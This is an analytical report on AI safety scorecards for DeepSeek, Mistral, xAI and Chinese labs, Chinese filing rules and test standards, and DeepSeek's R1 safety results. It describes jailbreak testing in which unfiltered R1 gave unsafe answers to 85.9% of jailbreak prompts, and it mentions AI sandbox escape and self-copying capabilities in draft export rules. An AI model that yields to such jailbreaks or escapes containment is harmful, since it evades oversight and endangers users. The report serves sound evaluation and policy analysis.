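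"Not Mentioned" is a fair record of the search. DeepSeek could have filled the cell by answering the survey, and didn't. However, V4 had been out for less than eight weeks when the evidence closed on 3 June, because DeepSeek released it after the institute had chosen its companies using a leaderboard from 11 April. A safety report on V4 that took as long as the one on R1 would have missed the deadline. The institute also doesn't say in its account of its method which languages the staff searched in.

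The rest of DeepSeek's column in this domain is also empty. The staff found no tests for cyberattacks, AI research without human help, deception, or manipulation. They also found no outside testing before release and no reward program for people who find dangerous behavior in the model.

The reviewers had to turn this column into a letter grade. Their scale defines a D as "fragmented assessments" and an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", with no grade for "can't tell". A reviewer who wanted to record that something was "Not Mentioned" in DeepSeek's documents therefore had to use "no credible assessment", which describes what DeepSeek did. DeepSeek got an F. The institute's written summary stays closer to the evidence, concluding that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral offered "little to no substance to assess".

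Risk Assessment makes up a sixth of the overall score. If DeepSeek had published tests good enough for a C+, the best grade any company got in this domain, and nothing else had changed, its overall score would have risen from 0.47 to between 0.74 and 0.85. That is a D-, one letter grade higher than it received but still near the bottom.

The index also treats gaps in American companies' documents as evidence of what the companies do. Its grading sheet has an entry for uplift trials, which are experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from an AI model. That entry is "Not Mentioned" for both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, but in the summary it becomes a statement that no company conducts such trials on the models in the index. The inference is safer for OpenAI and Meta than for DeepSeek, because they describe their biological tests at length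 and would probably have mentioned an expensive trial if they had run one.

### What the institute says it cannot tell

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, its staff find it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. For this reason, it left some practices out of its index, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, which companies rarely disclose.

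The index also states that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Since blank cells earn nothing, a company gets credit only for the tests it describes, whether or not the descriptions are accurate. This would favor companies that exaggerate their work over those that say little about it.

The reviewers disagreed about what to do with missing evidence. In the Governance and Accountability domain, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. The institute comments that a lack of incidents neither demonstrates good accountability nor documents a failure. All three companies got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault. Alibaba may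 have earned its grade elsewhere in the domain, but it is odd that it finished above three companies with no reported retaliation.

The scorecard doesn't show whether the F in Risk Assessment reflects anything beyond the grading sheet. The institute that publishes the scorecard keeps individual grades confidential, and its summary of the domain mentions no inside information about DeepSeek. The panel does include Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who may well know things about Chinese laboratories that the laboratories haven't published. An F based on such knowledge would be better evidence about practice than the empty cells are.

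Reports of the grades rarely include these caveats. The institute's press release for the previous edition was titled *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which is a claim about practice. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a *Fortune* article on the same edition, said in its headline that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible for existential safety. The headline was accurate, but reviewers in that domain grade, among other things, whether a company has published a credible strategy, so an F can come partly from a missing document.

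### How the treatment of Chinese companies changed

In the Summer 2025 edition, the institute failed both Chinese companies it covered, Zhipu (now Z.ai) with a score of 0.62 and DeepSeek with 0.37. It cautioned that it was grading self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies already faced regulation.

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) added Alibaba Cloud and gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation alongside the evidence. No Chinese company failed overall. Z.ai scored 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98, close to Meta's 1.10 and xAI's 1.17. The new summary may have helped, but the institute had also changed which companies and models it assessed and some of the indicators, so the scores alone can't show how much.

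The 2026 edition kept the summary, which sorts Chinese rules into five types, from national laws that carry fines to unenforced policy documents, and lists which ones are relevant to each domain. The institute wanted reviewers to stop judging Chinese companies by the norms of countries where companies regulate themselves and publish the results. According to the summary, Chinese companies may make few voluntary safety commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. It leaves open whether a company is more likely to keep its own promises, which are common in America, or to follow draft rules that aren't yet in force, which are common in China. For 2026 the institute added similar notes on the new laws in California, New York and Illinois.

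The summary helps a Chinese company most where China has a binding rule. One indicator covers whether a company marks its models' text and images as AI-made. The staff found no such marking of text at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. They entered "Yes" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba without needing a company document, because a Chinese standard requires marking and the government acts against companies that don't comply. The inference is sensible, but it treats a legal duty as evidence of compliance, which is a milder version of treating a policy as proof of practice. For biological weapons, the summary gave reviewers no reason to read "Not Mentioned" any differently, because it reports that no binding national rule addresses frontier risks.

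The Chinese companies' scores fell again in 2026. DeepSeek lost more than half of its points, and Z.ai and Alibaba lost less. In Risk Assessment, all three dropped to an F, Z.ai from a D+ and the other two from a D. This domain covers only each company's current flagship model, so a developer that reports late can lose credit whenever it releases a new model.

Z.ai and Alibaba improved in Current Harms over the same period, Z.ai from a D to a C- and Alibaba from a D+ to a C-. That domain includes four sets of benchmark scores, which outsiders can measure without the developer's help. On one of them, Stanford's AIR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, slightly above GPT-5.5. The two companies therefore did better where outsiders could test their models than where reviewers needed documents. One possible explanation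 is that they do plenty of work they don't publish. Another is that they train their models thoroughly to refuse bad requests, as Chinese content rules encourage, but never test what the models could do without the refusals.

Benchmark scores, good or bad, can't show whether a developer ran safety tests without publishing them. The index includes a set of virology questions that a model ought to refuse, so a lower score is better. DeepSeek V4 scored 100, the worst possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5 even though Google publishes its biological-risk tests, so DeepSeek's score doesn't show that it ran no tests.

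As of October 2026, the Summer 2026 edition is the latest, and the Future of Life Institute features it on its home page.

### Mistral and xAI

Mistral is a useful check on explanations that depend on China. Its column in Risk Assessment is almost identical to DeepSeek's, with "Not Mentioned" for every dangerous capability. It has published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey. Chinese politics can't explain these gaps, and neither can documents that English readers are unable to find. Mistral and DeepSeek are both smaller than the American leaders, and both let anyone download their best models. These similarities may explain more of DeepSeek's silence than its nationality does.

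Mistral finished below DeepSeek partly because its models did worse in external tests. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.40 on AIR-Bench, against 0.78 for DeepSeek V4. This part of the grade reflects how the model behaves, regardless of what the company has published. Mistral's F for Safety Frameworks is harder to interpret. The company signed the European code of practice and may have sent a full framework to officials in Brussels, so the reviewers may have failed it for lacking a document that exists but isn't public.

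xAI has the opposite problem. It publishes more about frontier risks than any of the Chinese companies in the index. It has had a risk management framework since 2025, and its model card for Grok 4.1 gives test scores in biology, chemistry and hacking. The reviewers weren't impressed. One found "gaping holes" in the tests, and the framework doesn't say who has the authority to stop a release when a model crosses a danger threshold. The thin model card still earned xAI a D- in Risk Assessment, one step above the companies that published nothing useful.

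xAI's overall score of 0.65 is nevertheless lower than those of Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no frameworks at all. It failed Current Harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. So the index isn't simply a count of documents. A company can publish a framework and fail, or publish none and pass, if barely.

### What other scorecards measure

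SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in risk management, has a narrower scope. According to the Future of Life Institute, it analyses and ranks companies' public safety frameworks. Its criteria are how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, how it plans to reduce the risks, and who is responsible for doing so. A good rating means that the company has written a good policy, whether or not it follows it. If a company has no public framework, SaferAI has nothing to assess.

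Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Its researchers check 100 items, such as whether a developer reveals where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use the model. The 2025 edition was the first to include DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14. Because the index measures only disclosure, researchers can score a missing document without guessing what happens inside the company. For the same reason, the index is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a model is safe.

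Bad ratings from three organizations may all reflect the same missing document, so they aren't necessarily independent evidence. Some of the overlap is deliberate. The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's criteria for its Safety Frameworks domain and uses evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers do the grading. An assessor who has already judged testing less likely because DeepSeek published no biological-weapons test on V4 shouldn't lower that estimate again because of DeepSeek's F in Risk Assessment.

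### Why secrecy can still deserve an F

There is a good case for giving silent companies low grades anyway. A bank refuses to lend to a firm that won't show its accounts, even if it doesn't believe the firm is bankrupt. The public is in a similar position with DeepSeek V4. If biological-weapons tests exist and only DeepSeek's staff have seen them, nobody outside can check whether the tests were hard enough or whether the company drew the right conclusion. A business that wants to use the model can't rely on such tests, and neither can a foreign government considering an agreement to slow down AI development.

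Low grades for missing documents also give companies that care about the index a reason to publish, since even a mediocre result then scores higher than publishing nothing.

A low grade for missing documents is justified as a mark for accountability, meaning how far a company lets others check its work, but it doesn't measure how much safety work the company does. An F for accountability would be just as reasonable whether the probability that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability tests was 5% or 90%, because outsiders can't inspect the tests in either case, so nobody can use the F to estimate that probability.

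For members of the public deciding whether to trust a model today, secret tests are mostly as useless as no tests. But whether DeepSeek tests in secret or not at all matters a good deal to someone negotiating with the company, who needs to know whether to ask it to open an existing testing program or to start one. It also matters for predicting what DeepSeek would do with a dangerous model, since a company that has never looked for a danger can't hold back a release because of it.

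The institute could give one grade for what a company lets outsiders check and another for what the evidence suggests it does, and allow "unknown" for the second. Until then, readers can check the entries behind a grade in the grading sheet. On outside testing before release, DeepSeek's entry is "No public mention", while Z.ai's entry cites the company's own survey answer that it commissioned no such tests. Both companies got an F in Risk Assessment, but only Z.ai's entry is direct evidence that the tests didn't happen.

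## What Chinese rules make developers test, and what record it leaves

The AI Safety Index drew mainly on public documents, but Chinese chatbot providers send their security assessments to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed this process, but not their test results. Outsiders can therefore often tell that a Chinese company tested something, but not how well its model did.

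### Who has to file, and when

The Chinese word 备案 refers to two different filings. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Han Kun, traces the older one, for algorithms, to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, voices, images and video) from January 2023. These rules require a company to file its algorithm within ten working days of launching a service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people.

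The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, introduced the filing that matters more for chatbots. The measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilize people have to carry out a security assessment and file the service before launch. Regulators read that condition broadly and don't limit it to social media. Apple, Samsung and Huawei have all filed the AI assistants on their phones, according to udn's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了*.

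A provider applies to its provincial cyberspace administration, and the national administration completes the filing. According to a law-firm article, Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, the application has to explain the model's origin and training data, what the service can do and how the company controls its content. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing gave two months as the new average for filings there in February 2026. That is long enough for a real review, but the figure doesn't show what reviewers do in that time.

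A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter procedure called registration (登记), which the provincial regulator handles alone. Writing prompts for the filed model or connecting it to the company's own documents doesn't usually change this. Retraining the model might, because the company then controls a different model from the one the regulator reviewed. Mondaq notes that no public rule sets how much retraining a company can do before registration is no longer enough.

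| What the company does | Duty under the generative AI rules |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and offers it to the mainland public as a chatbot | Security assessment and national filing |
| Runs somebody else's unfiled open model on its own servers for the mainland public | Normally the same |
| Builds a public app that calls a filed model directly | Registration with the provincial regulator |
| Gives its own staff an internal AI tool | Generally none |
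| Publishes model weights and runs no public service in mainland China | Apparently none |

The last row is an inference from the scope of the Interim Measures, which exclude research and development that doesn't involve a generative service for the mainland public. Model weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so the duty to file should fall on whoever turns the model into a service. DeepSeek and Alibaba also run chatbots, so they have to file anyway. But their filings cover the chatbots, which may use different versions of the models that foreigners download.

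Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they license certain AI technology abroad. Releasing model weights can trigger this requirement because weights can count as such technology, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A week later, a social media account of the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and upcoming models. This registration covers technology leaving the country and is separate from the security assessment of a chatbot.

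### The national standard

The Interim Measures require an assessment but don't describe the test. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which developed from the 2023 draft by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 issued a first final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. Unlike the draft, it included a check on the security of the hardware and software that a model depends on, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The national standard replaced TC260-003 as the main reference on 1 November 2025. All the figures below come from CSET's English translation of the standard's final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

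The standard is formally voluntary. The catalogue page *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as recommended, which is what the "T" in its number means, and the appendix with most of the test procedures is "for reference". However, its introduction presents it as support for filing, registration and testing, so a provider that ignores it would have to persuade the regulator that some other test was as good. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted the standard, so they know it well, but this doesn't show that they run the tests properly.

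The tests revolve around a list of 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
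| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to somebody's health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the provider must check a random sample of its content. It can't collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content showing one of the first 29 risks. The provider repeats the check after collection, then filters all the data and samples what remains. For each type of data, such as text or images, people review at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

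The provider also builds a keyword list and several banks of test questions. The list has at least 10,000 words and phrases that point to the first two groups of risks, and the provider updates it every week. Keywords are a crude way to find bad content, so the standard also describes classification models, which are programs trained to sort text or images into categories. These models must cover all 31 risks.

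The main question bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers every language and type of content that the service offers. The minimum numbers in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider decides which risks the remaining 870 cover. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and software judges answers to at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers have to be free of all 31 risks. The 90% applies to what the model produces before the provider's filters remove anything, so users of the finished chatbot may see fewer bad answers than the test found.

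Two smaller banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. Without the second bank, a model could pass by refusing every question that mentions Chinese politics. The provider tests the model on at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

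The standard covers security as well as content. Providers have to check the software they build on for security holes, inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave), watch for attacks by users, and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that run it. They also need a procedure for reassessing the model after every important update.

All this should leave a large internal record. To check the annotators, who label training examples, a reviewer looks for records of their training and exams, and for at least ten sets of logs showing that nobody reviewed their own work. For backdoors, the reviewer looks for a written method and evidence that somebody used it. A company that followed the standard could answer many questions from an outside auditor.

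### A version that passes and a version that fails

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. People read 1,000 of its answers and find one of the 31 risks in 62 of them, so the qualified rate is 93.8%. Software checks answers to another 1,000 questions and flags 71, for a qualified rate of 92.9%. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and wrongly refuses 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%), so it passes all four checks.

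The company then gives the next version heavier safety training. People find 20 bad answers in 1,000, software flags 25, and the model refuses 297 of the 300 forbidden questions. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 harmless ones, or 8%, including ordinary questions about Chinese history. The limit is 5%. A model has to pass every check, so the second version fails, even though it did better than the first on every other check.

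The pass marks apply to the average across all the risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. A company whose question banks are as small as the standard allows would have 50 questions on terrorism among the 2,000 in its main bank and 20 among the 500 that the model must refuse. Random samples would contain about 25 terrorism questions from the main bank and 12 from the refusal bank. A model that handled all of these badly and every other question well would score about 97.5% on its answers and 96% on its refusals, and pass.

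The provider also writes its own test questions. The standard sets minimum numbers of questions and requires monthly updates, but it doesn't set a level of difficulty. A company that tests only crude requests any modern model would refuse might report the same 97% as a serious company that tests the tricks people really use. An official who read the questions could tell the difference, but the public can't.

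### Labels and incident reports

Some duties apply after launch. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible label and hidden information in the file. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, another law-firm article, reports that the major Chinese platforms published their labelling measures when the rule took effect, and that more than 30 companies in Shanghai tested whether they could read each other's hidden labels. Outsiders can check compliance by generating an image and inspecting both the image and its file data, which is unusual among Chinese AI rules.

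Incident reports are harder to see because they go to the authorities. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators must tell the provincial regulator within four hours about any cybersecurity incident above the lowest of four severity grades. A TC260 guide published the same month applies this to generative AI. The serious incidents it names include large data leaks and grave violations of socialist core values. A provider should report such an incident immediately if it happens five times in 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a bad effect on society. A Chinese developer with no public record of incidents may have had none, or may have reported them only to the regulator.

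### How to search the registers

The Cyberspace Administration of China announces new filings every month or two. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had been filed by 31 October 2026, and 955 apps or functions built on filed models had been registered. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services, and hundreds of registered apps can use the same model.

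An assessor should start with the national list, which the regulator attaches to its announcements, then check the provincial ones. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong announce their own additions, according to the related headlines under Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The regulator publishes filed algorithms in separate lists. Checking the product itself is quicker, because an app already on the market must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, either prominently in the app or on its details page.

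| Search term | Meaning | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 生成式人工智能服务 已备案信息 | Information on filed generative AI services | The national and provincial lists |
| 生成式人工智能服务 已登记 | Registered generative AI services | Apps built on filed models |
| 备案号 or 上线编号 | Filing number or registration number | The notice in an app or on its details page |
| 算法备案 or 深度合成服务算法备案 | Algorithm filing, or filing of deep-synthesis algorithms | The algorithm lists |
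| 安全评估 | Safety or security assessment | Company statements and law-firm guides |

It helps to search for the company's legal name as well as its brand. Apple's entry is under 苹果技术开发（上海）有限公司, its Shanghai subsidiary. DeepSeek is headquartered in Hangzhou, but the national standard lists a Beijing company of the same name among its drafters, so a thorough search would try both cities. Alibaba's services are also spread across provinces. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) lists the numbers from Chinese records for the iPhone, including ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 for the Qwen chatbot and Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 for Alibaba's image generator, which a search of Zhejiang's list alone would miss.

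Each number consists of a place, the name of the service in Latin letters and a string of digits that seems to begin with a date. An assessor should use the date in the regulator's notice instead, because the two can differ. Apple's number appears to point to June 2025, but the notice on the company's phone service gives 8 July 2026 as the filing's completion date.

An entry for a phone service gives the name of the service, the company that filed it, the device and the date. It doesn't include a test score, a sample question or the assessment report. The lists contain only completed filings, so outsiders can't tell from them how many applications the regulator turned down or how often it made a company fix something before accepting its filing. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the review is strict.

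### Frontier risks

Nothing in the standard measures whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If an answer explained how to grow a pathogen, a tester could fail it under some of the 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or endangering somebody's health. But a model that refuses to answer would pass, even if anyone who downloads it could train it to stop refusing.

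The AI Safety Index of July 2026 found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss them, and its second version suggests grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. But the framework is only advice, so a developer can disregard it without breaking any rule, and no filing depends on it. The same is true of the voluntary pledges that Chinese companies have signed and of tests by the state-linked institute CAICT.

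In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued draft rules for the ethics review of AI research. Some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems, would need a second review by outside experts. This could make a laboratory explain a risky project before starting it, which few developers promise to do in their published safety policies. But the review couldn't replace dangerous-capability tests, because it would assess a research plan rather than the finished model.

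China's rules have changed a little since the index stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July, and China's planning agency spoke that month of speeding up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the proposed bans cover AI with high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and copying itself. Western safety frameworks list many of the same capabilities. The official explanation, as reprinted by IT之家, includes the aim of keeping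 AI under human control.

If the ministries adopt the list, companies that want to export advanced models may have to run something very like a dangerous-capability test to find out which rules apply to them, because they can't know whether a model has a high success rate at escaping from a sandbox unless somebody measures it. That would be new in Chinese regulation. Whether companies will have to test is still a guess, because the list is a draft, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes even the scope of the interim registration as unsettled, and a general-purpose model may fall outside an entry written for attack tools.

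For most large models, the draft uses simpler measures. A model would need an export licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train or ranked in the top ten on a recognized leaderboard. None of these criteria requires anyone to look for danger. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and automatically license open-source releases. Beijing may mainly want to know what is leaving the country. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) similarly interprets the interim registration as a way to collect data before the ministries decide what to license.

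### Enforcement

Chinese regulators punish companies that fail to complete the required filings. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against abuses of AI, and made failure to file or register one of its first targets. By July it had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to a Mondaq article. The article also describes an unnamed company that added a model that had already been filed to its product and assumed it didn't need to complete any procedure itself. Local inspectors made it correct the omission.

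In a similar campaign in 2025, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents by June at the local regulator's direction. The regulator also summoned the operators of Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content. Mondaq found that penalties across the country were mostly for content and missing filings.

These totals show that filing is a real obligation, but they are little evidence of how well companies test. The regulator's total of 14,000 products covers every sort of violation and doesn't separate unfiled services from apps that spread rumours or pornography. Inspectors can also spot a missing filing number or an obscene chatbot from outside the company, but they would have much more trouble detecting that a company wrote easy test questions or marked its own answers generously. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce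 the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models.

### What a completed filing supports

An assessor who finds a filing can be fairly confident that the company prepared a content safety assessment and that regulators accepted it. For content tests, a filing is much better evidence than a general statement on a company website, because the company had to satisfy regulators who could keep its product off the market. The filing doesn't show whether the model scored 91% or 99%, or how hard the questions were.

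The filing may also be old. Qwen's number seems to date from September 2023, before TC260 had published a draft of its standard. It still appeared in the iPhone records three years later, although Alibaba had released many Qwen models in that time. The standard expects a company to reassess its model after each important update, but those assessments are internal, and the number alone doesn't show whether Alibaba carried them out. Of the 1,245 filings on the list in October 2026, about 60% date from 2025 or earlier, and most of those will have come before the national standard took effect.

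Developers need a filing for their chatbots whether or not they test for biological weapons risk, so a filing is no evidence either way about such testing. The likelihood ratio is about 1, and an assessor who thought there was a 40% chance that a company ran these tests should still think so after finding its filing number.

A missing filing can have several explanations. The company may have filed under another legal name or in another province, or its app may use another company's filed model, which requires only a registration. It may also have no public service in mainland China, like a laboratory that only publishes weights. If none of these applies and the chatbot is open to the Chinese public, the company is probably breaking the law, and an assessor would have good reason to doubt that it did the content tests.

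## Reading a late disclosure: DeepSeek's safety report in Nature

A filing shows that a company tested its chatbot but doesn't give the results. DeepSeek published some of its own safety results for R1 in September 2025, eight months after it released the model, in the supplement to an article in the journal *Nature*. It already had content-safety results in August, but someone who searched then would have found no safety results and might have concluded that DeepSeek had none. It is much harder to tell whether DeepSeek ran any of the tests before it released R1, and the report contains nothing on dangerous capabilities.

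### From preprint to journal article

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 along with a preprint, a paper posted online before outside experts have reviewed it. It described a second round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) meant to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. The preprint gave no test results showing how safe R1 was afterwards.

DeepSeek then submitted the paper to *Nature*. In response to referees' comments, it toned down wording that made the model sound human and added details about the model's training data and safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Nature* published the article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on 17 September, with the safety report in section 4.3 of the supplement. A day later, the journal's editorial *Bring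 us your LLMs* (2025) argued for peer review of AI models. By then, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, 10.9 million times.

A referee's question can prompt a company to write up tests it ran long ago or to run new ones, so the fact that DeepSeek added safety details after the referees' comments doesn't show when it ran the tests. *Nature* publishes the referees' comments and the company's replies in a peer-review file, which is a good place to check. A reply like "We have added our results" suggests older tests than "we have now carried out the tests you requested".

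An assessor also has to check which version of a paper they are reading. In January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preprint with a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which includes an ethics and safety statement and has the safety report in an appendix. The new version has the same web address as the old one, so a reader who opens it today could easily think that DeepSeek published the safety results with the model. The preprint server keeps the earlier versions, so an assessor can compare them with the new one to see what DeepSeek added.

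### What DeepSeek tested

DeepSeek's safety report starts with the filter in the company's own chatbot service. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If there is a match, it sends the dialogue to another DeepSeek model, V3, with instructions to check R1's answer against 11 rules. The system uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the dialogue. Among other things, the rules forbid discriminatory language, help with making weapons or controlled biochemicals, advice on getting around network restrictions, and predictions of stock market crashes. They also require answers to comply with local laws and policies. DeepSeek printed V3's instructions in full, but not the keyword list.

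The report then gives R1's scores on six public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They cover subjects such as self-harm, social bias, fraud and copyright, and one also checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. DeepSeek ran only two itself, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench, and copied the other four scores from HELM, an independent testing site at Stanford University. Because DeepSeek did not produce those four scores, they are good evidence of how R1 behaves but no evidence that DeepSeek tests its models.

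DeepSeek also wrote its own test. It divided content safety into 28 categories, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The categories overlap a good deal with the 31 risks in the Chinese national standard, including ethnic and religious discrimination, threats to national security and the disclosure of trade secrets. DeepSeek added some of its own, such as the ethics of marriage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek checked a sample of these grades against human judgments and found they agreed more than 95% of the time.

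DeepSeek used the same questions in two further tests. For the first, it translated them into 50 languages, using only a sample of the questions for less common languages, which gave 9,330 questions in all. For the second, it wrote 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and attached them at random to the original questions.

### Results with and without the filter

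DeepSeek compared R1 with several other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | R1 with filter | R1 without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench score (higher is safer) | 83.3 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 35.0 |
| Average of the six public benchmarks | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| In-house questions: unsafe answers | 10.7% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 25.2% |
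| In-house questions: refusals | 3.6% | 50.4% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| With jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 26.2% | 12.1% | 4.3% | 85.9% |
| With jailbreaks: refusals | 21.9% | 79.8% | 87.3% | 1.9% |
| Score across 50 languages | 88.3 | Not reported | 85.9 | 74.2 |

Which R1 column matters depends on how the model is used. The filter is part of DeepSeek's service and doesn't come with the weights, so the last column applies to a company that runs R1 on its own servers, unless it builds its own filter, as DeepSeek recommends. The figures for Claude and o1 include whatever filters Anthropic and OpenAI apply. Comparing them with the filtered R1 is a fair way to judge which chatbot is safer, but that comparison doesn't cover the millions of downloads of R1 that are separate from DeepSeek's chatbot.

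Small differences in the table mean little. Out of 1,120 answers, Claude gave only about 25 more unsafe ones than R1 with the filter, and GPT-4o may have graded up to 5% of the answers differently from a person. The gap between R1 with and without the filter is far too large for such errors to explain.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the unfiltered model's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is about right for plain questions, since GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of them. It is wrong for jailbreaks, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 30.4% of the questions and R1 to 85.9%. DeepSeek says that open models do worse against jailbreaks because people run them without a filter, but this can't be the whole explanation. V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1, gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of the jailbreak questions without a filter. Something in how DeepSeek made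 R1 seems to have left it much easier to trick than V3.

DeepSeek's explanation for R1's poor HarmBench score is also incomplete. DeepSeek attributes the score to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". But R1 failed 65% of the test without the filter, so copyright could explain all the failures only if at least 65% of the questions were about it, and HarmBench has several other kinds of question.

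R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In DeepSeek's report, the unfiltered safety score rose from 35.0 to 58.0 when DeepSeek hid this reasoning and scored only the answers. Much of the harmful material was therefore in the reasoning, which anyone who runs the downloaded model can read. In a separate test, the state-linked institute CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found sensitive material in 6% of R1's reasoning, according to ChinAI.

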